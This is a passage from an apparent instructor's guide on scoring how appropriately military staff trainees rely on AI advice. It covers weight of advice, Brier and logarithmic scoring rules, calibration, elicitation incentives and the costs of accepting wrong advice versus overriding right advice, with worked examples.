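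How an instructor describes an aid's accuracy also affects how appropriately trainees rely on it. Du and colleagues gave 60 people a simulated surveillance task with an automated threat detector. One group learned how often the detector was right when it sounded an alarm and when it stayed silent. Another learned its overall accuracy. A third learned how often it sounded when a threat was present and stayed silent when there was none. The third group relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower.

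Du and colleagues explain why with the example of an airport scanner that catches 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags. If only 1% of bags contain a threat, an alarm is right just 16% of the time, and few people can work that out in their heads. In the convoy exercise, the AI is right 68% of the time when it disagrees with trainees, and that is the figure they can use directly.

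## Scoring revisions of numerical estimates

Many staff questions have numerical answers, such as the hours to a river crossing or the tonnes of fuel a convoy will burn. A student who estimates 40 tonnes, sees the AI's figure of 60 and settles on 50 has neither accepted the advice nor overridden it, so acceptance rates and d-prime don't apply. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), weight of advice (WOA) is the only common measure of reliance that extends to numerical estimates. WOA requires the student's first answer, which the two-step protocol collects.

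WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For the fuel question this is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A student who keeps the first estimate gets 0, and one who adopts the AI's figure gets 1.

The WOA formula doesn't include the correct answer. If the convoy burns 60 tonnes, the student should have adopted the AI's figure, and if it burns 40, the student should have kept the original estimate, but WOA is 0.5 in both cases. It measures how much the advice influenced the student, which Raees and Papangelis call "mere reliance" as opposed to appropriate reliance. An instructor who rewards a high WOA gives the best mark to students who always accept the AI's figure, and one who rewards a low WOA gives it to students who always ignore it. A target of 0.5 doesn't fix this, because a student can reach it by averaging the two estimates every time without reading the case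 file.

### What people do with numerical advice

The measure goes back to Harvey and Fischer's *Taking advice* (1997). They gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task, then stopped the feedback and offered advice. Even experienced people took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced people also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a way of sharing responsibility. A staff officer might do the same when estimating fuel with AI advice, and a high weight of advice (WOA) would then reflect a wish to share responsibility more than confidence in the AI.

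Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, and then showed them another student's estimate. The mean weight of advice (WOA) was 0.27. Students who knew more history gave the advice less weight (0.20) than those who knew less (0.33). The advice still reduced the average error from 56 years to 45.

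*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 39% of the way to the advice. They moved 48% of the way when the experimenters' description of the advisor suggested high quality, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested low quality. The actual accuracy of the advice did not independently predict how much weight people gave it. The true average may be below 39%, since the analysis found signs that studies that found less movement were missing from the literature.

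Research with AI advice gives broadly similar weights. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology staff estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In their final estimates, the staff gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's figures and 0.55 to their own earlier ones. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged how likely it was that someone in a photograph was over 21. The weight they gave the AI was about 0.03 higher for every 10 points of extra belief in its accuracy and about 0.03 lower for every 10 points of extra confidence in their own estimate.

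### Faults in the ratio

WOA is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the divisor is zero. It is also unstable when the two are close. A student who starts at 59 tonnes, sees 60 and ends at 62 gets a WOA of 3. If the student's other nine answers all have a WOA of 0.3, this one raises the average from 0.3 to 0.57. The usual precaution is to leave out cases where the gap between the first estimate and the advice is below some minimum.

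The instructor also needs a rule for values below 0 or above 1. In the fuel example, a final estimate of 30 tonnes gives −0.5 and one of 70 gives 1.5. Such values are fairly rare. Yaniv found that over 95% of final estimates fell between the first estimate and the advice. Researchers often set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Bailey and colleagues point out that setting negative values to 0 biases the average upwards. For example, a student who ignores the AI but recalculates each answer might score 0.2 half the time and −0.2 the other half. The true average is 0, but the adjusted average is 0.1.

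Rosbach and colleagues use a version that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by that distance plus the distance still left to the advice, so it ignores whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. With a first estimate of 40 and advice of 60, a final estimate of 45 scores 5 / (5 + 15), and a final estimate of 30 scores 10 / (10 + 30). Both equal 0.25. A pathologist who ignored the AI but gave a slightly different figure two weeks later would therefore appear to have relied on it. This flaw matters less when comparing conditions. Average reliance, measured this way, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when the pathologists had only ten seconds per image, and random changes of mind probably can't explain the whole rise, since the weight in the regression rose too.

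An average can also hide what a student does from case to case. A mean of 0.5 could come from a student who always moves halfway to the AI's figure or from one who adopts it half the time and ignores it the other half. Yaniv's mean of 0.27 was partly such a mixture, with 58% of the individual weights at 0.3 or lower and 22% at 0.7 or higher. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, argued that people mostly either choose one of the two estimates or average them. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, summarise Soll and Larrick's four experiments as showing that people chose one estimate in close to 50% of cases, averaged in about 20% and used some other weight in the rest.

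Himmelstein (2022) models this in two stages. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then, if compromising, decides how far to move. An instructor can use these stages without fitting the statistical model by reporting how often a student declined, adopted or compromised, along with the average WOA of the compromises.

The choice of average can also change which source of advice appears more influential. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people on a university course played a city manager forecasting such things as applications to a grant programme. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand and labelled some as coming from the city's own AI system and some as coming from a personal AI assistant. The average WOA was 0.38 for the city's system and 0.41 for the personal assistant. When the researchers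 instead fitted a single weight to all the revisions by least squares, they got 0.65 and 0.55, which reverses the order.

The fitted weight counts each case in proportion to the square of its gap. If a student ignores advice 10 tonnes away and fully adopts advice 40 tonnes away, the average WOA is 0.5 but the fitted weight is 1,600 / 1,700, or 0.94. People in the experiment must have moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when the gap was large. By comparison, changing the rules for small gaps and extreme values had little effect, moving the averages for AI advice by no more than 0.01. The fitted weight avoids dividing by a tiny gap, but it is still calculated without the true value.

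### The best constant weight

Suppose a student gives the AI's advice the same weight, w, in every case. The best value of w depends on how large the student's and the AI's errors are and on whether the two tend to make the same errors.

1. The final estimate is (1 − w) × the first estimate + w × the advice, so its error is the same mixture of the two errors.
2. Let T be the trainee's mean squared error, A the AI's, and C the average product of their two errors. C is zero if the errors are independent and average out to zero.
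3. The mean squared error of the final estimate is (1 − w)²T + w²A + 2w(1 − w)C.
4. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

best w = (T − C) / (T + A − 2C)

With independent errors, this reduces to T / (T + A), the formula that Bednarik and Schultze derive. If the student's errors have a standard deviation of 20 tonnes and the AI's 10, then T is 400, A is 100 and the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8.

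| Constant weight on the AI | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (ignore the advice) | 400 |
| 0.39 (the average in the meta-analysis) | 164 |
| 0.5 (average the two) | 125 |
| 0.8 (best) | 80 |
| 1 (adopt the advice) | 100 |

Bailey and colleagues call 50% a rational weight, but that holds only if the person and the advisor are about equally accurate. In this example, a student who averaged the two estimates would do worse than one who copied the AI. The best weight on the AI's estimate is still below 1, because the student's estimate contains information that the AI's lacks.

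That changes if the student and the AI make the same mistakes, for example because they relied on the same outdated fuel table. With a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, C is 50, the best weight rises to 0.875 and the lowest possible error is 94. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is exactly 1 and the student's estimate adds nothing. With a higher correlation, the best weight is greater than 1, because the student makes a larger version of the AI's error. The AI's figure is then probably wrong in the same direction as the student's, and moving past it lowers the expected error. A WOA above 1 is therefore not always a mistake, although few students would have grounds to move past the AI's figure deliberately.

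Students don't know these quantities and have to guess how much better the AI is. Bednarik and Schultze calculate the effect of a wrong guess. If the student in the example thinks the AI's error variance is three-quarters of their own when it is really a quarter, they will give the AI's estimate a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8. Their mean squared error is then 106, which is still better than averaging. Choosing one estimate outright is riskier. A student who chooses with no idea which is closer in a given case must pick the AI's at least 11 times in 12 to match averaging.

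Yaniv's data also suggest that the exact weight given to advice has only a small effect on accuracy. Students gave the advice a weight of 0.27, while the best weight, calculated for each answer using the true date, averaged 0.44. But adding 0.17 to every student's weight would have reduced errors by only about 3% to 5%. Students already got most of the benefit by giving the advice some weight.

### Squared error against the best constant weight

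One way to make the score depend on the true value is to grade the squared error of the final estimate. In the following four fuel questions, two students start with the same estimates. The selective student varies the weight given to the AI's advice, and the halfway student always averages the AI's estimate with their own.

| Correct answer | First estimate | AI's advice | Selective student's final | Halfway student's final |
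| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62 | 40 | 60 | 56 | 50 |
| 45 | 50 | 70 | 54 | 60 |
| 80 | 60 | 90 | 78 | 75 |
| 30 | 35 | 55 | 43 | 45 |

Both students have a mean WOA of 0.5. But the selective student's mean squared error is 72.5, and the halfway student's is 155.

Like final accuracy, squared error can reward blanket trust. In the earlier example, copying the AI gives 100, while a student who always moved 39% of the way would get 164. Comparing each student with the best constant weight for their own log fixes this. For the four questions, T is 233.5, A is 338.5 and C is 23.5, so the best constant weight is 0.4 and its mean squared error is 149.5. The selective student's error is 77 lower. No constant weight, including 0 and 1, can give an error below 149.5.

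A student could beat the best constant weight even when the AI is much more accurate. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 20 tonnes for the student and 10 for the AI, the best constant weight gives a mean squared error of 80. Someone who could always pick the closer of the two estimates would get about 61.

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 60 tonnes adds as much as 36 errors of 10 tonnes. That suits fuel estimates, because a large shortage can stop a convoy and a small one may not matter. But it also means that one misread question can decide a student's grade. Squared errors in hours and in tonnes also can't be averaged together. To combine them, the instructor can divide each error by a pilot group's typical first-estimate error on the same kind of question before squaring it.

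### The difference between good and bad advice

The other way is to keep WOA but calculate it separately for good and bad advice. The WOA difference is the mean WOA when the advice was closer to the truth than the first estimate, minus the mean WOA when it was farther away. A positive difference is the numerical counterpart of accepting right advice more often than wrong advice. The AI was closer on the first and third of the four questions, where the selective student's weights were 0.8 and 0.6. It was farther away on the other two, where the weights were 0.2 and 0.4. The selective student's WOA difference is therefore 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. The halfway student gets zero, as does anyone who uses the same weight every time.

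Yaniv found something similar in an experiment where the computer made up advice by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years, so that half of it pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Across the published groups, students gave an average weight of 0.34 to advice that pointed towards the truth and 0.28 to advice that pointed away from it, so they could tell the two apart only slightly. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI less weight when its estimates were poor, but still moved towards them.

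The WOA difference penalises some sensible compromises. Suppose the correct answer is 52 tonnes, the student first says 40 and the AI says 66. The AI is slightly farther from the truth, so the student scores better by ignoring it, even though moving halfway would give 53, which is almost exactly right. The best weight for a single case is (truth − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate), which is 0.46 here. Leaving out cases where this weight falls between, say, 0.25 and 0.75 limits the score to cases where one estimate was clearly better.

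A student can also earn a positive WOA difference by looking only at the size of the gap. When the AI is more accurate than the student, a large gap usually means that the student is wrong. If errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 20 tonnes for the student and 10 for the AI, the AI is closer in 85% of cases where the gap exceeds 20 tonnes and in 62% of the rest. A student who adopts the AI's figure when the gap exceeds 20 tonnes and ignores it otherwise would have a WOA difference of about 0.25 without reading any files. To prevent this, the instructor can write the questions so that good and bad advice come with similar gaps, as in the table above.

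But people may give less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate. In another of Yaniv's experiments, the more knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.33 to nearby advice and 0.17 to distant advice. That makes sense when the advisor is a less knowledgeable student, because a distant estimate is then probably the advisor's mistake. An officer who treats a highly accurate AI the same way will reject its advice when it is most useful.

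Attachment to a first answer can lower the WOA difference as well as RAIR. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's, even though they had the same information about past accuracy.

Students also don't always act on what they know about the advice. In *Using advice and assessing its quality*, Harvey and colleagues (2000) gave people advice from four sources and asked them to make a judgment and estimate the probability that each piece of advice was correct. Combining the advice according to those probabilities gave better answers than people's own judgments. A student may rightly doubt the AI's fuel figure and still move too far towards it, so asking how likely the AI is to be right can reveal knowledge that isn't apparent from the final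 estimate.

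## Scoring the trainee's stated probability that the AI is right

In the optional last field of the log, trainees can state how likely the AI is to be right, which helps distinguish between trainees who make the same decision. Suppose two students accept the AI's answer that the convoy route is impassable. One thinks the AI is 95% likely to be right, while the other noticed something odd in the engineer's report and puts it at 55%. If the AI turns out to be wrong, only the second student came close to catching the error, and an instructor would want to teach the two differently.

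In a yes-or-no exercise, the instructor can get the same probability by asking how likely the route is to be passable. If the AI says the route isn't passable and a student gives it a 30% chance of being passable, the student is giving the AI a 70% chance of being right. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used this kind of question to train people. Participants first looked at 100 pictures of cells without AI help and typed the probability that each one was a blast, an immature blood cell. After every 50 pictures, they saw what chance of a $4 bonus their probabilities would have earned them under the Brier score.

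### The Brier score and why honesty pays

Let p be the stated probability as a fraction, and let y be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of (p − y)² over all the cases. Lower scores are better. A trainee who says "80%" scores 0.04 on that case if the AI is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

In the running example, the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. A trainee who always says 100% loses nothing on those 80 and a full point on each of the other 20, for an average score of 0.20. Always saying 80% gives a score of 0.16, 50% gives 0.25, and 0% gives 0.80.

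The Discriminating trainee can partly tell good advice from bad. This trainee says 96% in 50 cases, where the AI is right 48 times, and 64% in the other 50, where it is right 32 times. The trainee's score is 0.134, which is better than the score for any of the constant answers.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe is correct.

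1. A student believes the AI has a chance q of being right and reports p.
2. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².
3. Multiplied out, this is p² − 2pq + q, which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q).
4. The second term doesn't depend on the report. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the only best one.

The first term is also the average penalty for a dishonest report. A student who believes 80% but says 70% loses only 0.01 on average, and one who says 60% loses 0.04, so small misreports barely affect the average score.

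### Uncertainty, calibration and resolution

You can't tell from a Brier score of 0.134 whether the trainee was good at spotting the AI's errors or just good at choosing sensible percentages. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate the two in 1973. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, applied it to people's confidence in their own answers, and it works the same way for confidence in an AI's answers.

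Group the cases by the percentage the trainee stated. Then:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the overall share of cases in which the AI was right. Here it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for every trainee. Calibration error is the squared gap between a stated probability and the share of cases given that probability in which the AI was right, averaged over all cases. Resolution is the squared gap between that share and the overall share, averaged the same way.

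The Discriminating trainee has no calibration error, because the stated probabilities of 96% and 64% matched how often the AI was right in each group. Both rates are 16 percentage points from the overall 80%, so resolution is 0.16², or 0.0256, and the score is 0.16 + 0 − 0.0256 = 0.1344.

The skill score compares the trainee's Brier score with the one they would get by stating the AI's overall accuracy (the base rate) every time. It is 1 − (Brier score / uncertainty), so higher is better. The table also includes an Exaggerating trainee, who sorts the cases into the same two groups but says 99% for one and 30% for the other.

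| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 100% | 0.040 | 0 | 0.200 | −0.25 |
| Always 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.250 | −0.56 |
| Always 0% | 0.640 | 0 | 0.800 | −4.00 |
| Discriminating trainee (96% or 64%) | 0 | 0.026 | 0.134 | 0.16 |
| Exaggerating trainee (99% or 30%) | 0.058 | 0.026 | 0.193 | −0.20 |

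A trainee who always says 80%, the AI's accuracy, is perfectly calibrated. This is the safe policy for someone with no skill, since anyone who knows the AI's accuracy can follow it without reading a case file. Yet this trainee gets a better raw Brier score than the Exaggerating trainee, who knows much more about where the AI goes wrong. Even blanket trust scores 0.20, only slightly worse than the Exaggerating trainee's 0.193.

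The skill score does better on the blanket-policy test because no constant answer can score above zero. But it isn't equitable in the forecasters' sense, since it gives different scores to equally unskilled policies (0 for always saying 80%, −0.25 for always saying 100%). Jolliffe and Stephenson's title states that proper scores can never be equitable, so an instructor has to choose between a proper score and an equitable one.

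The calibration and resolution columns are more useful for teaching than the total. An instructor can quickly correct the Exaggerating trainee by saying, "When you say 30%, the AI is right 64% of the time." A trainee with no resolution needs practice at finding errors. *Beyond Accuracy* makes the same distinction for AI systems. Engineers can often fix a model's calibration after training with a simple adjustment, but improving its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones typically means changing the model or its training. Xu and colleagues also found datasets on which a model's confidence was about the same whether its answers were right or wrong.

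Resolution has two faults as a score. It ignores direction, so a trainee who said 64% for the better group and 96% for the worse one would have the same resolution of 0.026, and the mistake would appear only in the calibration error, which would be 0.102. It also rises by luck when trainees use many different percentages. A trainee who assigned ten different percentages to the 100 cases at random would have an expected resolution of about 0.015, more than half the Discriminating trainee's. If every case had its own percentage, resolution would reach its maximum of 0.16 whatever the trainee knew. Calibration error offsets the increase, so the Brier score isn't inflated, but the split between calibration error and resolution becomes meaningless.

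One fix is to offer five options, such as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Trainees still do best by choosing the option nearest their belief, because the expected loss grows with the distance from that belief.

A trainee can also get some resolution without examining the advice. In the running example, the AI is right in 88% of the cases where it agrees with the trainee's first answer and 68% of the cases where it disagrees. A trainee who states whichever figure applies gets a Brier score of 0.150 and a skill score of 0.06. They have learned something true about the AI, but they haven't looked for its errors. Scoring the disagreement cases separately removes this advantage. The base rate in those cases is 68%, and a trainee who always states it gets a Brier score of 0.217.

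### A rule that pays for blanket trust

Giving each answer one minus the absolute error, without squaring, is an improper rule because trainees can expect a higher score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Under this rule, a trainee who says 80% would get 0.80 if the AI is right and 0.20 if it is wrong, with higher scores better.

If a trainee believes the AI is right with probability q and reports probability p, the expected score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which equals (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p. This is linear in p, so the expected score is highest at a report of 100% when q is above one half and at 0% when q is below one half. A trainee who thinks the AI is 64% likely to be right expects a score of 0.54 for reporting 64% and 0.64 for reporting 100%.

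In the running example, a trainee who always says 100% scores 0.80 under this rule, while the honest Discriminating trainee scores 0.73. A trainee who understood the rule would stop reporting any doubt, and the instructor would lose the information the question was meant to collect.

### Extreme errors and the logarithmic score

The main alternative proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the trainee gave to what happened. Lower is again better. If the trainee says 80%, the score is −ln(0.8) = 0.22 when the AI is right and −ln(0.2) = 1.61 when it is wrong. This rule also rewards honest reports. If the trainee believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives the minimum at p = q.

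The two rules mostly rank ordinary answers in the same order. The logarithmic score is 0.41 for the Discriminating trainee, 0.50 for always saying 80%, and 0.69 for always saying 50%, which is the same order as before. The rules differ when someone is very confident and wrong.

| Stated probability when the AI is wrong | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
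| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a wrong "99.9%" hardly more than a wrong "99%". The logarithmic score penalizes the first much more, which makes sense if, for example, nobody inspects a bridge when the trainee is 99.9% sure the AI is right about it. The two scores can therefore rank trainees differently. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a trainee who always says 99% does better than one who always says 50% on the Brier score (0.196 against 0.25, where lower is better) but worse on the logarithmic score (0.93 against 0.69).

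Under the logarithmic score, a single "100%" on a case where the AI was wrong, perhaps typed in a hurry, makes the trainee's average penalty for the whole exercise infinite, however good the other answers are. An instructor who wants the heavier penalty can limit answers to between 1% and 99%. For most courses the Brier score is the easier choice, because the penalty for the worst possible answer is one point and the total splits easily into calibration and resolution.

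### From a probability to a decision

If both kinds of error are equally bad, a trainee should accept the AI's answer when it is more likely to be right than their own. In a yes-or-no disagreement, that means accepting whenever they think the AI is more than 50% likely to be right.

When a question has three or more possible answers, the trainee's stated probability that the AI is right isn't enough to determine whether they should accept its answer. Suppose a convoy can cross a river at a ford, a stone bridge or a railway bridge, and only one of them is open. The trainee chose the ford and the AI says the stone bridge. If the trainee gives the stone bridge 45%, the ford 30% and the railway bridge 25%, they should accept the AI's answer, although it is probably wrong. If they give the stone bridge 45% but the ford 50%, they should keep their own. For questions like this, the log needs a second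 field for the trainee's stated probability that their first answer is right.

*Beyond Accuracy* derives its model from this comparison and tests it on 110 people, who had to say which of four colours of dot was most common in a three-second animation. They rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then revise their answer. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 73% after seeing the advice. Knowing when to accept the advice helped them more than having a more accurate AI. At one extreme, a group had an AI that was right 66% of the time but whose confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, and people finished at 67%. At the other, the AI was right only 55% of the time but was nearly always more confident when it was right, and people finished at 78%.

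The Discriminating trainee shows why scoring decisions alone can miss this knowledge. This trainee's stated probabilities, 96% and 64%, are both above 50%, so the trainee would accept the AI's answer in every disagreement. Final accuracy, RAIR and RSR would be the same as for blanket trust. But the area under the ROC curve, calculated from the stated probabilities over all 100 cases, is 0.75, well above chance.

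That knowledge is useful even when it changes no answers. Of the AI's 20 errors, 18 are in the 64% group. Staff who have time to double-check half of the answers would find those 18 by checking that group, but only about 10 by picking cases at random. The knowledge could also change decisions if accepting wrong advice did more harm than rejecting good advice, because the threshold for accepting would then be higher than 50%, perhaps higher than 64%.

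### Whether people report honestly

The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that people want the best average score and can see how to get it. Economists have tested these assumptions with monetary rewards. Many of them use a version of the Brier score called the binarized scoring rule, in which a smaller squared error gives a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2013) designed the rule in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* so that honesty would be best whether or not a person likes taking risks.

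Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, used this rule to score answers from students at the University of Pittsburgh. The experimenters picked one of two urns at random, told the students the chance that it was the red one, and asked them for the probability that it was red. The students only had to repeat the number. They could win $8, and the instructions said that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning.

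One group could also see how each answer affected their chances. For a student who knew that the chance of red was 80%, the choices included these:

| Answer | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Students who saw the payoffs gave false answers 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who didn't. Only 15% of the students who saw the payoffs gave the true number every time, while 50% of the others did.

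Students who saw the payoffs also tended to move their answers towards 50%. Some explained afterwards that answering 50% guaranteed them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. This weakness was foreseeable from the proof. Someone who believes 80% but answers 70% lowers their overall chance of the prize by one percentage point and greatly raises their chance in the worse case, which a cautious person may prefer. But risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the students' answers, since their choices between gambles did not predict who misreported.

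Danz and colleagues found the same problem with the ordinary quadratic rule, which pays according to the Brier score directly. False answers were more common with the payoffs shown (39.2%) than hidden (25.6%), particularly for probabilities other than 50%. The problem also appeared when students had to work out the probability from balls drawn from the urn. When the evidence pointed moderately one way, 11.6% of answers were exactly 50% with the payoffs shown, compared with 2.9% with them hidden.

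Later work mostly supports these findings. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards 50%, but it reanalyses the original data, so it can't show that other people would behave the same way. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule produced larger errors than asking people without rewarding accuracy, and took more time and effort. People who were good at reasoning about probability did no better under it. A review by the Pittsburgh group, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest answers.

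For a staff course, this suggests telling trainees that an honest answer gives the best expected score, without showing them the table of what each answer earns. Hiding the rule entirely would be hard to defend to students whose grades depend on it, but may not be necessary. Another group in the 2022 experiment heard how the prize draw worked, without the numbers, and gave false answers 24.5% of the time, about the same as the group that heard nothing. The experiment on judging ages from photographs in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* took the stricter approach. Participants were told that honesty gave them the best chance of a $6 bonus, and were offered the details only at the end.

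Hedging harms some measures more than others. Suppose the Discriminating trainee moves both answers 30% of the way to 50%, which is about the shift that Danz and colleagues estimated for known chances of 20% and 80%. The reports become 82% and 60%. The Brier score worsens from 0.134 to 0.145, entirely because calibration error increases, while resolution and the area under the curve don't change. If the trainee reports exactly 50% on every case, however, the reports contain no evidence of discrimination.

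Danz and colleagues also suggest asking coarser questions, such as whether a probability is above the level that would change a decision. In a yes-or-no exercise where both kinds of error are equally serious, that level is 50%, so the question is equivalent to asking whether the trainee would accept or override the advice. Giving trainees five options is a reasonable compromise between that question and letting them choose any percentage.

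### How well people judge when an AI is right

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people almost exactly the question in the log. Each person read a language model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, while others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

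Each model's own confidence was also extracted from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants didn't see these probabilities. The table compares how well people and models separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by the area under the curve.

| Model and questions | People | Model's own confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
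| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.592 | 0.781 |

People scored only a little above chance, which is 0.5. The invented Discriminating trainee scores 0.75, about the same as the models did when judging their own answers and far better than the people.

On the multiple-choice questions, people were also overconfident in the models. Some of this may come from the choice of questions, which Steyvers and colleagues picked to cover the range of model confidence evenly. As a result, GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set and PaLM2 on 50%. Someone who expected the models to be as accurate as usual would look overconfident on such a set. Baranski and Petrusic describe a long-established pattern in which people are overconfident in their own answers to hard questions and underconfident in their answers to easy ones. If confidence in an AI follows the same pattern, trainees could well underrate an aid that is right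 80% of the time or more.

In a second set of experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was right. The area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". A staff officer reading a fluent two-page course of action therefore has reason to be wary of feeling reassured by its length.

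However, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted wrong answers most often when they saw the solution with no explanation. The paper attributes this to participants knowing too little about the subject to judge the solution on its own.

Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their data, keeping only the responses that sounded unsure when the model was unsure and confident when it was confident. For these responses, people's stated probabilities were better calibrated and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. But their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because they had no better answer to switch to. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been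 right in 39%.

These models are several generations old, and the participants were members of the public who mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. Officers judging advice on their own profession may do better than 0.6. A course could check this by calculating the same area for its first exercise.

People can also improve with practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's stated confidence and judged whether its answer was correct. Over the trials they became more accurate, more discriminating and better calibrated, even in groups where the researchers had distorted the AI's confidence or reversed it so that high confidence meant a probable error. Learning what a number means may be easier than learning to find a flaw in a page of text, so the result may not carry over to an AI planner that states no confidence.

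A trainee's general opinion of the AI, collected at the start of the day, is a poor substitute for a probability stated for each case after reading the AI's answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people rated their confidence before each attempt at a task. Their confidence in themselves predicted how complete their answers would be, but their confidence in the AI did not, even though its advice improved the answers.

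## Choosing scores, error costs and the number of cases for an exercise

The Balanced trainee scores higher than the Cautious one on final accuracy, 83 to 78, because this measure counts accepting wrong advice and overriding right advice as equally bad. In many jobs, one of these errors is worse than the other. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the chatbot hasn't helped. If she acts on a wrong answer, she may give a patient the wrong dose.

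Before choosing any scores, an instructor should decide which error is worse, accepting wrong advice or overriding correct advice, and by how much. The instructor should then check that the exercise has enough cases, and try the scores on the policies of always accepting and always overriding the advice before any trainee sees them.

### Setting the costs of the two errors

Suppose a trainee loses five points for accepting wrong advice and one for overriding right advice. Everyone loses the same number of points on the seven cases where the trainee and the AI are both wrong, so those cases can be left out.

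| Response pattern | Cost of wrong advice accepted | Cost of right advice overridden | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blanket trust | 13 × 5 = 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Blanket distrust | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Balanced trainee | 3 × 5 = 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Cautious trainee | 1 × 5 = 5 | 14 | 19 |

Lower is better, so the Cautious trainee now leads.

The instructor can tell which trainee has the lower total cost without knowing the exact cost ratio. If accepting wrong advice costs k times as much as overriding right advice, the Balanced trainee's total is 3k + 7 and the Cautious trainee's is k + 14. These are equal when k is 3.5, so it is enough to agree whether the true ratio is above or below 3.5. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the same idea to compare judges' decisions with and without a risk-assessment tool. It finds the range of cost ratios for which the data favour one way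 of deciding, and the range for which the data are inconclusive.

At ratios above 14, blanket distrust has a lower error cost than either trainee who uses judgment. The instructor should therefore print the cost of the better blanket policy next to each trainee's total. At a ratio of five, that policy is blanket distrust, with a cost of 28 points. The Cautious trainee's total is nine points lower and the Balanced trainee's is six points lower.

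The costs also determine how sure a trainee should be before accepting advice.

1. The trainee thinks the AI is right with probability p.
2. Accepting its advice has an expected cost of 5 × (1 − p), and overriding it has an expected cost of p.
3. Accepting is cheaper when 5 × (1 − p) is less than p, which means when p is above 5/6, or 83%.

A trainee who thinks the AI is 64% likely to be right should therefore override it here, although accepting would be better if the two errors were equally serious.

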